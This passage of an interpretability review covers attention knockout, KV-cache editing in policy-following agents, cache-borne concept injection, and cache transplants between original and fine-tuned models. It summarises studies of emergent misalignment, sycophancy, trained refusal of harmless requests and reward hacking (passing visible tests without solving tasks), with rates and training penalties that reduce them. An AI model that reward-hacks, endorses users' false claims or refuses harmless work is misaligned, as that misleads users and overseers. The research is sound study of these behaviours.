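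On ordinary text, most of the benefit of reading earlier positions came from by-products. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training, 3.40 with myopic training, and 5.33 when it could not read earlier positions at all. Reading earlier positions therefore lowered the loss by 2.05, and the myopic model achieved 1.93 of that reduction, or 94%. Myopic training raised the loss more in larger models, up to the largest one tested, with 2.8 billion parameters. All training sequences were 64 tokens long, so the experiment does not show how much a model prepares over a long document.

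Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, add a third explanation. A model uses the same weights at every position, so a feature that is useful at some positions will also appear at others where it isn't. In tiny models trained on children's stories, myopic training raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, but parts of speech and grammatical relations remained about as easy to decode. They also ablated features in Gemma 2 2B and compared the effect on all later predictions with the effect on the next one. Features with a relatively large effect on later predictions contributed less than others to a linear map that predicts tokens further ahead. Decoding a future token from the residual stream is therefore poor evidence that the model computed that information for use at later positions.

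How far ahead a model prepares also depends on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), the computation before the first output token mostly held information about the next few tokens in an artificial grammar task, but held information about more distant tokens in a path-finding task.

The discussion so far covers why training puts useful information at earlier positions. To find out which of that information a particular answer depends on, we have to intervene on the links between positions.

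### Cutting the link between two positions

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva et al., 2023) introduced attention knockout, which stops position $t$ from attending to position $s$ in a few neighbouring layers. In every head of those layers, the experimenter sets the attention score from $t$ to $s$ to $-\infty$ before the softmax. The weight $a_{t,s}$ then becomes zero, as if the causal mask covered position $s$ too.

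"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" tests GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion) on prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model continues with "Apple". Blocking attention from the last position to the subject, "Beats Music", reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%, with the largest effect in the middle and upper layers. Blocking attention to the other words reduced it by 35–45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The last position thus seems to receive information about the relation ("is owned by") first and about the subject afterwards.

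By then, the subject's position holds many facts about the subject, retrieved before attention moves any of them to the last position. Geva and colleagues converted the position's residual vector into a ranking of vocabulary tokens and checked how many of the top 50 appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share rose to nearly half in the upper layers. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Zeroing layer outputs showed that the early MLPs contributed most of this information.

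A knockout also changes what the head reads from other positions. As *WISH* (2026) derives, the softmax redistributes the removed weight over the remaining positions in proportion to their original weights:

$$a'_{t,s} = \frac{a_{t,s}}{1 - \sum_{r \in R} a_{t,r}} ,$$

where $R$ is the set of blocked positions. If a head's weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, blocking the first position changes the others to 0.75 and 0.25. The head loses one input and reads two others at 2.5 times their normal strength, and either change could affect the answer.

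Setting the weights to zero after the softmax avoids the redistribution but makes the head's output unusually small. In a week-long project on GPT-2 small, cozyfractal and a co-author tried this on every pair of positions in a sentence about Mary and John. They found most of the links that earlier work on this task predicts, but also some strange ones, such as a strong link from "When" to "and". They suspected that the knockout had damaged the model, because "and" is the third token and has little else to attend to. The link disappeared when they instead patched in what the same heads had carried in a sentence with different names. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) controls for this problem by blocking other kinds of links in the same layers.

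Attention knockout can also miss a dependence. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025), which applies the method to a different architecture, warns that it may overlook information that flows along many weak links. In a code-completion prompt, cozyfractal and the co-author found that blocking individual tokens of the relevant function definition mostly had little effect, while blocking whole lines revealed a clear dependence. Knockout can also miss indirect routes. If an intermediate position has already read the subject, the last position can get the information from there, and blocking attention from the last position to the subject changes nothing.

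### An order whose status has changed

*Models Take Notes at Prefill* (Li, 2026) examines the indirect route through a practical problem. An AI agent that handles customer orders processes the same long policy for every request. Its provider can reuse the KV cache, but when one field changes, such as an order's status, the keys and values of all later tokens are out of date. Replacing only the entries for the changed field would take little compute.

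In Li's example, the policy allows the agent to cancel an order only if its status is "pending". When the status changes to "shipped", the right action changes from cancelling to denying the request. Li compared four states of the cache:

| Cache state | Keys and values of the status | Keys and values after it | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale | Old | Old | 0 by definition |
| Field-only | New | Old | −0.028 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.005 in Gemma-2-9B, 0.137 in Mistral-7B |
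| Full-downstream | New | Recomputed | 1.0 |
| Oracle | New prefill | New prefill | 1 by definition |

When only the status is refreshed, the model keeps acting on the old status. This is the important result, because the 1.0 in the third row is guaranteed. No earlier cache entry depends on the status, so refreshing it and recomputing everything after it gives the same cache as a new prefill.

A small calculation shows how a field can determine an answer completely and still have almost no effect when an experimenter refreshes it. Let $f$ be 1 for "pending" and $-1$ for "shipped". During prefill, a later position computes the conclusion $c = f$, and the last position computes

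$$y = 0.01 f + 0.99 c ,$$

where a positive $y$ means "cancel". With the old status, $y = 1$. Refreshing only $f$ gives $-0.01 + 0.99 = 0.98$, so recovery is $(0.98 - 1)/(-1 - 1) = 0.01$. If the model also recomputes $c$, then $y = -1$ and recovery is 1. Li's statement that the field's own keys and values drive less than 1% of the decision is about this direct effect, and even so it doesn't fit Mistral. The total effect of the status on the answer is 100%.

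### What the later positions hold

The positions after the status might hold only copies of it, which the last position then compares with the policy. Li tested this with two prompts in which the user's role was "verified_admin". Each prompt included a rule that the agent must escalate the request to a human if the user had a certain role, and the prompts differed only in the role that the rule named. The right action was to escalate if the rule named "verified_admin" and to carry out the request if it named "suspended_user".

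Copying the keys and values of every token after the changed word from one prompt to the other transferred the whole decision, with recovery between 0.998 and 1.009 in Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. When only the keys and values of the changed word were copied, recovery was between −0.007 and 0.007. The field was identical in both prompts, so the later positions must hold something other than a copy of it.

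The later positions could still hold a copy of the word in the rule, which the last position would then compare with the field. A further experiment makes this less likely, at least in Llama. Li averaged the residual vectors at one of the later positions for each of the two conclusions, balancing the field values so that the particular words cancelled out. Patching only along the difference between these averages recovered 22–23% of the decision in Llama, compared with 1% for a random direction. It recovered 10% in Gemma, 7% in Mistral and close to none in Qwen3-8B. This is reasonable evidence that these positions store the conclusion itself in Llama, but the evidence is weaker for the other models.

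Li also ranked the later positions by their individual effects and copied only the top eight, with eight random positions as a control.

| Model | Recovery from the top eight | Recovery from eight at random |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.009 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.74 | 0.035 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.79 | 0.005 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.94 | 0.53 |

Li concludes that a few specific tokens carry the decision. The first three rows support this, but in the last two, from the task of cancelling or denying, any eight positions recover about half of the decision, so the information must be spread much more widely there. In a typical prompt, the punctuation at the end of the rule and the instructions just before the answer had the largest effects. The punctuation is the more interesting finding, since one would expect the last few tokens before an answer to carry much of the decision.

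Li also ran the reverse of the field-only edit, leaving the field unchanged and replacing the keys and values after it with those from a prompt with the opposite conclusion. The model's decision followed the false conclusion, with recovery between 0.98 and 1.02 in the first three models, even though the last position could still attend to the true field. This is the study's strongest evidence that the decision depends on the later positions, because the setup of this test does not guarantee a recovery of 1.

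The conclusion also appears early enough for the last position to read it. In the same three models, a linear classifier could decode the conclusion from a later position 31–39% of the way up the layers. The answer at the last position settled only after 73–77%, about 12 layers higher. In Gemma and Mistral, the classifier could decode the conclusion at 19–26%, and the answer settled at 47–48%.

A small group of attention heads does most of this reading. In Li's experiments, patching the outputs of the 12 most important heads together at the last position recovered 0.78 of the decision in Llama and between 0.72 and 0.82 in the other three families, while patching 12 random heads recovered about zero. Writing the conclusion involves more components. Patching the most important writing heads at a single position recovered at most 0.28, probably because the model writes the conclusion at many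 positions.

Li also trained a sparse autoencoder on Llama's residual stream. Its best feature separated the two conclusions perfectly, but setting that feature to its value for the other conclusion recovered almost none of the decision. Setting the top 30 features together recovered 0.54 of it. Someone who relied on decoding alone would have picked the right position but overestimated the importance of the best feature.

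The experiments are small and use artificial prompts, built from templates in which a rule and a field determine one of two actions. The tests on heads used 12 prompts per model, and those on Gemma and Mistral used 18. The models have 4 to 9 billion parameters. Li works at the company Pine AI, and the paper also promotes cache editing as a way to run agents more cheaply. Checking the main result requires only a prompt, a changed field and access to the cache.

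### When refreshing the field is enough

The field-only edit works if the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. On Qwen3-8B, the edit recovered the decision completely with a chain of thought and not at all without one. While writing, the model can attend to the refreshed field again and produce new tokens whose keys and values reflect the current status. In one recorded example, the model wrote 926 tokens of reasoning after the edit, compared with 249 after a new prefill, so the edit saved work during prefill but added work during decoding.

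The field also matters more when the answer is nearly a copy of it. Refreshing the field recovered between 0.25 and 0.63 on questions that only required the model to look up an attribute, but between −0.012 and 0.054 on two-step questions and on rules in conversational language. Li therefore restricts the claim to conclusions that the model has to derive.

A result on Llama-3.1-70B suggests another limit. Li edited one field in a long user record. The program had computed the record's keys and values separately and inserted them into the prompt. Without a chain of thought, editing only the field recovered 0.55 of the decision, and also recomputing 16 later positions raised this to 0.84. The recovery from the field alone does not fit an account in which its direct effect is under 1%. Li still presents this as the same mechanism, because recovery rises as more later positions are recomputed.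 It is unclear whether the model's size or the way the program built the cache explains the difference.

### A concept that is only in the cache

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested whether the cache can also affect an answer through information that is not in the text. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which has 64 layers, and steering vectors for nine concepts, such as bread, fear and programming.

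Each trial had two turns. In the first, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added a concept's vector to the residual stream in layers 21 to 42 while the model processed a user message and a fixed reply consisting only of a pair of brackets. They then stopped adding the vector but kept the cache from that turn. In the second turn, the user asked whether the model detected an injected thought, and the reply began with the fixed words "The answer is". The researchers measured the probability that the next word was "yes", with and without the injection.

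This design isolates the effect of the cache. Both runs contain the same tokens, as in teacher forcing, so the model cannot infer the injection from anything it wrote. Both runs also use the unmodified model in the second turn, so the vector cannot act on the answer directly. Only the cached keys and values differ. The experimenters intervene on the residual stream, from which the model computes these keys and values, but the intervention affects the answer only through the cache.

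When the first message contained only a plain description of the experiment, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the message also included a document explaining how information flows through the cache and summarising earlier evidence of introspection, the injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. The cache's effect on the output depended heavily on the prompt. Someone who only sampled answers to the plain prompt would almost always have seen "no" and might have concluded that the injection had left no trace.

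The document also made the first message longer, so the vector acted on more tokens. In an earlier version of the experiment, *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, vgel tested whether length mattered by using filler text as long as the document. After "cat" was injected, the probability of "yes" was 4.2% with the filler and 53.1% with the document, so length explains little of the difference for this wording of the question. With a vaguer question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that filler text worked better than any of their documents.

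An injection could also make the model say "yes" more often to any question. For questions with clear answers, such as whether humans can breathe underwater, the probability of "yes" changed by less than 0.2 percentage points, and random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. But for factual questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, the probability changed by up to 25.8 points. Some of the 39.9% may therefore reflect greater uncertainty rather than detection.

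The cache retains some information about which concept was injected. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave the model a numbered list of the nine concepts and decoded its choice from a layer near the top. With the informative document, the choice carried 1.05 bits of information about the injected concept, out of a possible 3.17. The model correctly identified "programming" and "truth" more than 95% of the time, but it also often picked them when another concept had been injected, and it almost never identified "bread".

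Results from larger models are mixed. Qwen2.5-72B averaged 88.6% accuracy over trials with and without an injection when given the informative document. In Llama-3.3-70B, the same document reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, mainly because the model answered "yes" in 97% of trials without an injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that the injected concept may persist in the cache and influence later answers without the model representing that someone has interfered with it. Persistence alone still matters for choosing where to intervene, because it means a change can reach a later answer through the cache even when the text is the same and the steering has stopped.

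### When patching the stated fact has no effect

Replacing the cached keys and values of "pending" with those of "shipped" measures only what the last position reads directly from that token. The rest of the prompt has already used "pending" by then, so the answer can stay the same even when the model uses the status, as Li's experiments show. Attention knockout between the status and the last position has the same limitation.

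To find out whether the answer depends on the status, the researcher can change the status word and let the model recompute everything after it. If the answer stays the same, the model isn't using the status on that prompt, unless the same fact appears elsewhere. If the answer changes, replacing only the keys and values at later positions shows how much of the effect goes through them. In Llama, Li found an effect of about 0 for the status alone and about 1 for the later positions alone. The two add up to the total effect, so there is little sign of interaction between them.

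A patch to the residual stream during prefill can fail for the same reason. This may have happened when Cheng and colleagues replaced the vector at a country's name. In Li's models, the conclusion could be decoded from later positions by about a third of the way up the layers, or earlier. Patching the field halfway up the layers would leave that conclusion in place, so a null result there is weak evidence unless patches at lower layers also fail.

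## Moving the attention cache between models and between personas

Li's experiments changed the prompt but not the model. An experimenter can also keep the prompt fixed, have one version of the model process it and write the KV cache, and have another version generate the answer from that cache. This separates training's effect on what the model stores while processing the prompt from its effect on how the model computes each new token. In lightly trained models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, ways of responding mostly depended on which version wrote the cache, while new skills mostly depended on which version generated the answer.

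### The two directions of a transplant

Let $W_0$ be the weights of an original model and $W_1$ those of a fine-tuned version, a copy trained further on a narrow set of examples. Given the same prompt, the two models produce caches $C_0$ and $C_1$. Let $R(W, C)$ be the share of answers that show the trained behaviour when a model with weights $W$ generates over cache $C$. Without any intervention, $R(W_0, C_0)$ is usually near 0 and $R(W_1, C_1)$ is higher. Transplanting each cache into the other model lets us measure the other two combinations. If $R(W_0, C_1)$ is high, the fine-tuned cache is sufficient for the behaviour. If $R(W_1, C_0)$ is low, the fine-tuned model needs its own cache to produce the behaviour.

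In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) measured both for 12 behaviours in each of Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights and adds a change of limited rank, here 32, to each matrix. The original and trained models therefore have the same tokens, template and cache structure. Putting a cache back into the model that produced it changes nothing, so any effect of moving a cache between the two comes from the difference in weights.

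Four of the behaviours are response conventions: answering in German, writing without capital letters, refusing harmless requests, and reasoning step by step when the prompt asks for only the final number. Four are dispositions: sycophancy, which here means endorsing a user's false claims, and three versions of emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad medical, financial or extreme-sports advice also gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The last four are capabilities: extracting shipping records as JSON (a structured data format), parsing requests into a formal notation, and transcribing the pronunciation of Georgian and of Hungarian words.

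Loos and Eberle used three sizes of transplant. The smallest replaced the cache for every prompt token except the last, the next replaced it for the whole prompt, and the largest replaced it for the answer as well. In the largest, the reader samples each new token, both models process it, and the writer's keys and values for it go into the cache. The reader contributes only the computation at the current position. For each behaviour, Loos and Eberle used 43 to 150 prompts and sampled 20 answers per prompt.

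### Conventions, dispositions and capabilities

| | Behaviour mostly disappears with the original cache | Behaviour mostly survives with the original cache |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned cache produces it in the original model | German, refusal, lower case, misalignment, sycophancy; step-by-step reasoning in Qwen | Step-by-step reasoning in Llama |
| Fine-tuned cache does not produce it | Misalignment in Qwen, if the transplant omits the last prompt token | JSON, parsing, Georgian and Hungarian pronunciation |

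Most behaviours are in the top left or bottom right cell, but the table leaves out some partial effects. With the fine-tuned cache, the original Qwen2.5-7B wrote only about 48% of its answers in lower case, and the reverse transplant also only partly changed this behaviour. The Llama entry at the top right is weak evidence that the cache and the weights are each enough, because the original Llama already reasoned step by step fairly often.

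Misalignment rates are low even without a transplant. Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers 0.0% of the time before training on bad medical advice and 7.2% of the time after. With the largest transplant, the original model gave them 4.8% of the time, two thirds of the fine-tuned model's rate. In that case the fine-tuned model had processed the answer so far as well as the prompt, so the result does not show that its processing of the prompt alone is enough to produce the effect.

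The largest transplant gave the original model everything the fine-tuned model had computed at earlier positions, including those in the half-written answer. The original model still could not extract the records or parse the requests. For these capabilities, the trained weights therefore seem to matter at the position where the model makes its prediction.

The capabilities also differ from the conventions in how much the cache has to supply, which may matter more than the labels. A prompt alone can make the original model follow any of the conventions, so the cache only has to select something the model can already do. For the JSON task, a cache would have to supply key names, unit conversions and codes that appear only in the training data. For the parsing task, it would have to supply 194 labels that the prompt never lists. Loos and Eberle point out that other researchers have trained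 caches specifically for reasoning tasks and matched the accuracy of fine-tuning, so their own result describes what ordinary fine-tuning writes to the cache rather than what a cache can hold.

A low score after a transplant can also mean that the model's output has become incoherent. When the fine-tuned models generated parses with the original model's cache for both prompt and answer, 41% of answers in Qwen3.5-4B, 34% in Llama and 17% in Qwen2.5-7B ended in loops of repeated labels or closing brackets. Part of the fall in accuracy comes from these loops, so the fall is poor evidence that the skill itself was in the cache. Loops were rare in the other conditions. A second model graded answers in the conventions and sycophancy tests for coherence, and those produced after transplants scored about as well as those from the unmodified models.

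### The tokens that carry most of the effect

To find the positions that matter, Loos and Eberle transplanted the cache token by token from the start of the text. They used teacher forcing, with answers that the writer had generated, and scored the reader's predictions with

$$s(k) = \frac{D_0(k)}{D_0(k) + D_1(k)} .$$

After the first $k$ positions are transplanted, $D_0(k)$ is the average KL divergence from the reader's predictions to the original model's, and $D_1(k)$ is the average KL divergence from the reader's predictions to the fine-tuned model's. The score is 0 if the reader predicts like the original model and 1 if it predicts like the fine-tuned one. Because the score is a ratio, it is 0.5 whether both divergences are 0.1 or both are 10, so it doesn't show whether the reader has moved away from both models.

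With the fine-tuned model's cache in the original Qwen2.5-7B, the score for most conventions and two of the three kinds of misalignment rose quickly within the system prompt, the standing instructions before the user's message. It rose mostly at the name in "You are Qwen" and at template tokens, which mark where each turn begins and ends. The score hardly changed during the user's message, then rose again at the template tokens between the message and the answer, especially the last one. This second rise was large for the dispositions. That explains why adding a single token to the smallest transplant could change the rate of misalignment.

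In the reverse direction, more of the effect came at the end of the prompt, probably because the fine-tuned model still processes every token that the transplant has not yet reached. It can write the behaviour into the cache at the last few positions even if the earlier cache entries come from the original model.

Qwen3.5-4B, a hybrid model, shows this concentration most clearly. In 24 of its 32 layers, it keeps a fixed-size recurrent state that summarises all tokens so far, and a short record of the most recent inputs, instead of keys and values for each token. A transplant in these layers replaces the state, so an experimenter cannot replace one earlier token's contribution separately. The behaviours nevertheless followed the same pattern as in the other two models. The model has no system prompt, and almost the whole shift took place at the nine template tokens before the answer. When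 the fine-tuned cache was transplanted up to the end of the user's message, the score for conventions and dispositions was only 0.02 to 0.17.

Loos and Eberle observe that the template tokens are identical in every training example, and suggest that fine-tuning therefore stores the behaviour at those positions. Another possible explanation is that the final template tokens come after the user's message and can attend to all of it. Training with a template that varies between examples could distinguish between these explanations.

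### How stronger training changes the result

Loos and Eberle trained more models to answer in German and repeated the smallest transplant at different learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. With the original model's cache, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B never answered in German at rates up to the usual $10^{-5}$, but it did so 64% of the time at $10^{-4}$ and 86% at $2 \times 10^{-4}$. The fine-tuned model's cache made the original model answer in German 78–97% of the time at all these rates. As the learning rate rose, the behaviour therefore moved from the top left cell of the table towards the top right.

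A simple threshold would have this effect. Suppose a behaviour appears when the contributions of the cache and the weights add up to at least 1. If the cache contributes 1.2 and the weights contribute 0.4, the cache alone is enough but the weights alone are not. If stronger training triples both contributions, the weights contribute 1.2 and are also enough alone, although the ratio between the two contributions is unchanged. A behaviour's cell therefore depends partly on how strongly the behaviour was trained.

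Full fine-tuning, which changes the weights without limiting the rank, had a similar effect at lower learning rates. With the original cache, 60–62% of answers remained German at $10^{-5}$ and 97% at $3 \times 10^{-5}$. At the higher rate, the fine-tuned cache produced German in the original model only 21% of the time. Loos and Eberle conclude that the cache then carries little of the behaviour. Training may also have changed the keys and values so much that the original weights could no longer use them. A failed transplant in this direction can't distinguish between these explanations, and the same doubt applies to the capabilities.

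Fully fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama gave misaligned answers 5–8% of the time. When the transplant covered some or all of the prompt but not the answer, the rate was at most 1% for the original model with the fine-tuned cache, and at most 2% for the fine-tuned model with the original cache. Under this training, misalignment mostly needed both the fine-tuned weights and the fine-tuned cache. A finding that misalignment is in the cache may therefore not hold for a different training method or model.

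### Restoring the original cache at the template

A slightly earlier study, *The Piggyback Hypothesis of Generalization* (2026), tested the template's role in emergent misalignment. According to Loos and Eberle, the study replaced a misaligned model's cache at every position before the user's message with the original model's cache, and this restored aligned answers. The same replacement made a model trained to give terse answers write long ones again. The hypothesis is that a behaviour learned on one subject can spread to unrelated questions through the tokens that all prompts share.

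The researchers then used this finding to design a training method. While the model learns its task, a penalty keeps its keys and values at the template positions close to those of the original model. The penalty reduced the unwanted generalisation. This result supports the hypothesis more strongly than the transplant alone, because the model generates from a cache it computed itself rather than one that mixes states from two models.

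In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, the same group (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used residual-stream patches to study why some behaviours appear only under the system prompt used in training while others spread to all prompts. They propose that models have a default persona, a standard assistant character that also influences behaviour under other personas. Training under a prompt close to this default would change what the personas share, so the trained behaviour would spread widely.

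Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned 120 models, covering four behaviours, 15 system prompts and two base models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. They define narrowness as the rate of a behaviour under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts. For example, Qwen3-4B trained to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant" did so in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others, a narrowness of 16.6 points. Behaviours were narrower when the training prompt put the model's residual stream further from its default state, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama. They also trained a model to respond under a "playful mentor" prompt as it would by default. When they then taught it reward hacking (passing the visible tests without solving the task), narrowness fell from 18.5 points to −0.1.

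As the fine-tuned model processed the prompt, they patched it by replacing its residual stream at one layer with the original model's. They patched either the system prompt and the tokens that open the user's turn, which mattered more for narrow behaviours, or the tokens that open the assistant's turn, which mattered more for broad ones. In the reward-hacking model trained as a helpful assistant, patching the opening tokens of the assistant's turn at layer 16 lowered the rate from 72% to 46%.

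A patch at layer 16 is a weaker intervention than a cache transplant at the same positions, because it leaves the cache below that layer unchanged and the fine-tuned weights compute the rest. After a very early patch, these weights have many layers in which to recreate the behaviour, while a very late patch leaves most of the cache unchanged. Zhao and colleagues found the largest effects in the middle layers and treated this as evidence that these layers matter. But a peak in the middle could also appear if the behaviour were spread evenly over the layers.

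The difference may also explain why the results seem to conflict about position. Emergent misalignment spreads broadly, so the persona results suggest it should be mainly at the opening of the assistant's turn, yet the Piggyback transplant removed it from positions before the user's message. Replacing the whole cache at those positions also changes what the later template tokens read, whereas a patch at one layer leaves the lower layers readable. The result also depends on the template. In Qwen3.5-4B, which has no system prompt, a model given the original cache up to the end of the user's message still predicted almost exactly like the fine-tuned model, with a score of 0.98 to 1.00.

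Zhao and colleagues also propose a training penalty, but theirs applies to the model's output, keeping answers under the default prompt close to the original model's. In the goblin example, it reduced the rate under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly to 61.0%. In reinforcement learning on programming problems, it cut reward hacking from 42–55% to at most 0.2%. These results show that preserving default behaviour limits the spread, but they don't establish where the model stores the persona, because the penalty can act through any weights or positions.

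Replacing a cache can also remove the effects of wanted training. Loos and Eberle cite work in which Lin and colleagues gave instruction-tuned models the caches of their untuned base models. Most of the tested models became more harmful, and the transplanted values mattered more than the keys.

### Transplants between versions of larger models

Tao, Jin and Zhao (2026), in *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?*, moved caches between successive versions of models with 30 to 750 billion parameters. They wanted to save computation after an update, but one of their tests resembles the transfer of a convention. The prompt contains a lookup table of many key-value pairs, and the model must give the value for one key. An answer counts as correct only if it begins with that value.

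DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, which has had no instruction training, scored 0% with its own cache because it usually restated the question. It scored 91% on contexts of about 2,000 tokens and 35% on contexts of 32,000 when given the cache of the instruction-trained DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The cached text included the instruction to return only the value, so the base model may already have been able to find the value and needed the cache only for the format. That would agree with the results for conventions in the smaller models.

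The format doesn't always follow the cache. An earlier version of Qwen3-30B-A3B also scored 0%, because it began with reasoning and the test allowed only eight tokens. On the shortest contexts, the updated version scored 80% over that same cache and 88% over its own. In these experiments the reader processes the question and everything after it, including the last template tokens. Those tokens mattered a lot in the smaller models, so this may be why the Qwen reader kept its own format.

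An average score can hide changes in both directions. On contexts of 32,000 tokens, the updated DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 49 of 192 answers right with its own cache and 60 with its predecessor's. Swapping the cache corrected 24 wrong answers but made 13 right ones wrong, for a net gain of 11.

Tao and colleagues also tested how a transplanted cache acts within a single layer. At three layers of the updated model, they replaced the incoming residual stream and the layer's own cache, separately and together, and measured the change in the attention output relative to its original size. At layer 37, the median change was 0.019 when they replaced only the cache, 0.473 when they replaced only the residual stream, and 0.530 when they replaced both. The source cache had already altered the residual stream in earlier layers, so replacing the layer's own cache added little.

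Restoring the cache at late layers can therefore fail even when the cache caused the original change. Tao and colleagues tested this on four answers that the transplant had spoiled. Restoring the cache in layers 36 to 42 corrected one of them, while restoring the attention outputs of the same layers corrected all four. Four chosen cases can't show how often this happens, but the mechanism follows from the order of the layers.

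### Two personas with the same weights

A transplant can also use one model with two system prompts. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression*, used Llama-3.1-8B with two invented characters, a terse emergency nurse and Priya, an anxious graduate of a coding course. They turned to the cache after finding that the model largely undid their steering of single late layers at each step. They recorded the cache while the model answered as Priya, then ran the nurse prompt and replaced its cache with the recorded one after each step, either in all layers or in one band of layers.

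They counted how many marker phrases typical of Priya, such as "bootcamp", "um" and "I'm so sorry", appeared per 100 words of text. They also measured lexical diversity, the number of different words divided by the total, which falls when the model repeats itself. For the internal state, they took the residual stream at layer 28 and calculated its distance from the nurse's average state minus its distance from Priya's. A positive gap means that the state is closer to Priya's.

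| Layers replaced | Gap at layer 28 | Markers per 100 words | Lexical diversity | Gap with identical tokens | Markers with identical tokens | Diversity with identical tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | −1.38 | 0.3 | 0.85 | −1.09 | 0.0 | 0.82 |
| 9–20 | 3.83 | 15.5 | 0.77 | 3.60 | 10.7 | 0.60 |
| 21–31 | 4.09 | 10.5 | 0.39 | 2.42 | 9.2 | 0.38 |
| All | 3.96 | 24.8 | 0.65 | 2.83 | 3.3 | 0.57 |

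In the main experiment, replacing the attention cache in the middle layers, the late layers or all layers moved the internal state at layer 28 about equally far towards Priya, but the texts were very different. With the middle layers replaced, the model used many of Priya's phrases and repeated itself relatively little, while replacing the late layers produced heavy repetition. Measuring only the internal state would have made the three transplants look equally successful.

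Sun and colleagues also compared the cached values with Priya's and found high similarity within each replaced band. That similarity follows from the method, because the values substituted there are Priya's. The gap at layer 28 is better evidence, although layer 28 is itself one of the replaced layers in the late band.

Besides the persona, the recorded cache holds the keys and values of the words that the model generated as Priya, so the transplant could work by importing her text. The last three columns of the table show a control for this. Two runs process the same tokens, one with the nurse prompt and one with Priya's, and at each step the nurse run receives keys and values from the other. For layers 9–20 the gap was almost unchanged (3.60 compared with 3.83), so imported words cannot be the whole explanation there. However, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, the tokens still come from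 a run that the intervention has affected, so this is not an independent test of the persona alone.

The control also suggests that the repetition isn't caused only by the model lacking a cached record of its own earlier words. That record is missing in the main experiment when all layers are replaced, because the cache contains a different answer, and this could easily make the model repeat phrases. But the repetition remained in the control, where the cache contains a record of the same tokens.

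The control's result for all layers is hard to explain. If the replacement covered the whole cache, including the system prompt, the run would have the same weights, tokens and cache as an ordinary run with Priya's prompt, so its output should read like hers. In a separate baseline, the unmodified model with Priya's prompt used 17.5 markers per 100 words over its first 40 words, with a diversity of 0.85. The control gave 3.3 and 0.57. Perhaps it replaced only the entries for generated tokens, or the entries ended up at the wrong positions because the two system prompts differ in length. Either would make this row a different test from the main experiment.

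These results come from one model and one pair of personas, which Sun and colleagues chose because they were unusually far apart. Each condition had ten answers of up to 50 tokens, all to one question about a dead sourdough starter. In a check with three longer answers of up to 150 tokens, the middle-layer transplant kept producing markers at about the rate of the unmodified Priya prompt.

The marker count is the weakest part of the evidence. Many of Priya's phrases are hesitations and apologies, which damaged text may contain for other reasons. "Three months" is also on the list, and with all layers replaced the model sometimes wrote "three months, three months, three months". Each repetition raises the score, which may partly explain why this transplant scored higher than the unmodified model with Priya's own prompt. Sun and colleagues therefore do not claim to have controlled the persona,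 and they base their conclusions mainly on the internal measurements.

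## Steering over many generated tokens: residual stream, keys and values compared

Sun and colleagues deliberately put another run's cache into the nurse's run. Ordinary steering also changes the cache, usually as a side effect. When an experimenter adds a vector to the residual stream while the model writes, the layers above compute the new token's keys and values from the changed stream and store them. Later tokens attend to these entries, and the experimenter adds the vector at those tokens too, so its effect can be larger on the hundredth token than on the first.

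### How repeated steering builds up

Suppose the experimenter adds a vector after layer $\ell$ at every decoding step.

1. At the first step, the layers above $\ell$ process the changed residual stream, which shifts the prediction.
2. These layers also store the keys and values they compute from it, while the entries in layers 1 to $\ell$ stay the same.
3. The next token reads only unchanged entries in layers 1 to $\ell$. It then receives the vector, and in the layers above it also reads the first token's changed entries.
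4. The model stores changed entries for this token too, and the process repeats.

A simple recursion describes this if we treat the change as a single number. Let $\delta_t^{j}$ be the change in the residual stream at the $t$-th generated token, $j$ layers above the injection. If the prompt has $P$ unsteered tokens and every token attends equally to itself and all earlier ones, then

$$\delta_t^{0} = c, \qquad \delta_t^{j} = \delta_t^{j-1} + \frac{g}{P+t}\sum_{s=1}^{t} \delta_s^{j-1} .$$

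$c$ is the size of the added vector, and each attention layer passes on a fraction $g$ of the average change in its inputs. The first term is the change that the token itself carries up through the layers, and the second is the change it reads from the cache. The table shows the change at the top of the model for $c = 1$, $g = 0.1$ and a prompt of 100 tokens.

| Layers above the injection | 1st token | 100th token | 900th token | Limit |
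|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.40 | 1.46 |
| 20 | 1.02 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 6.7 |

Because attention averages over positions, the change grows only while the share of steered tokens in the context grows, and it levels off at $(1+g)^n$ for $n$ layers. If the experimenter also steers the prompt, the change is at its limit from the first token. If later layers counteract the vector, $g$ is negative and the change shrinks over time.

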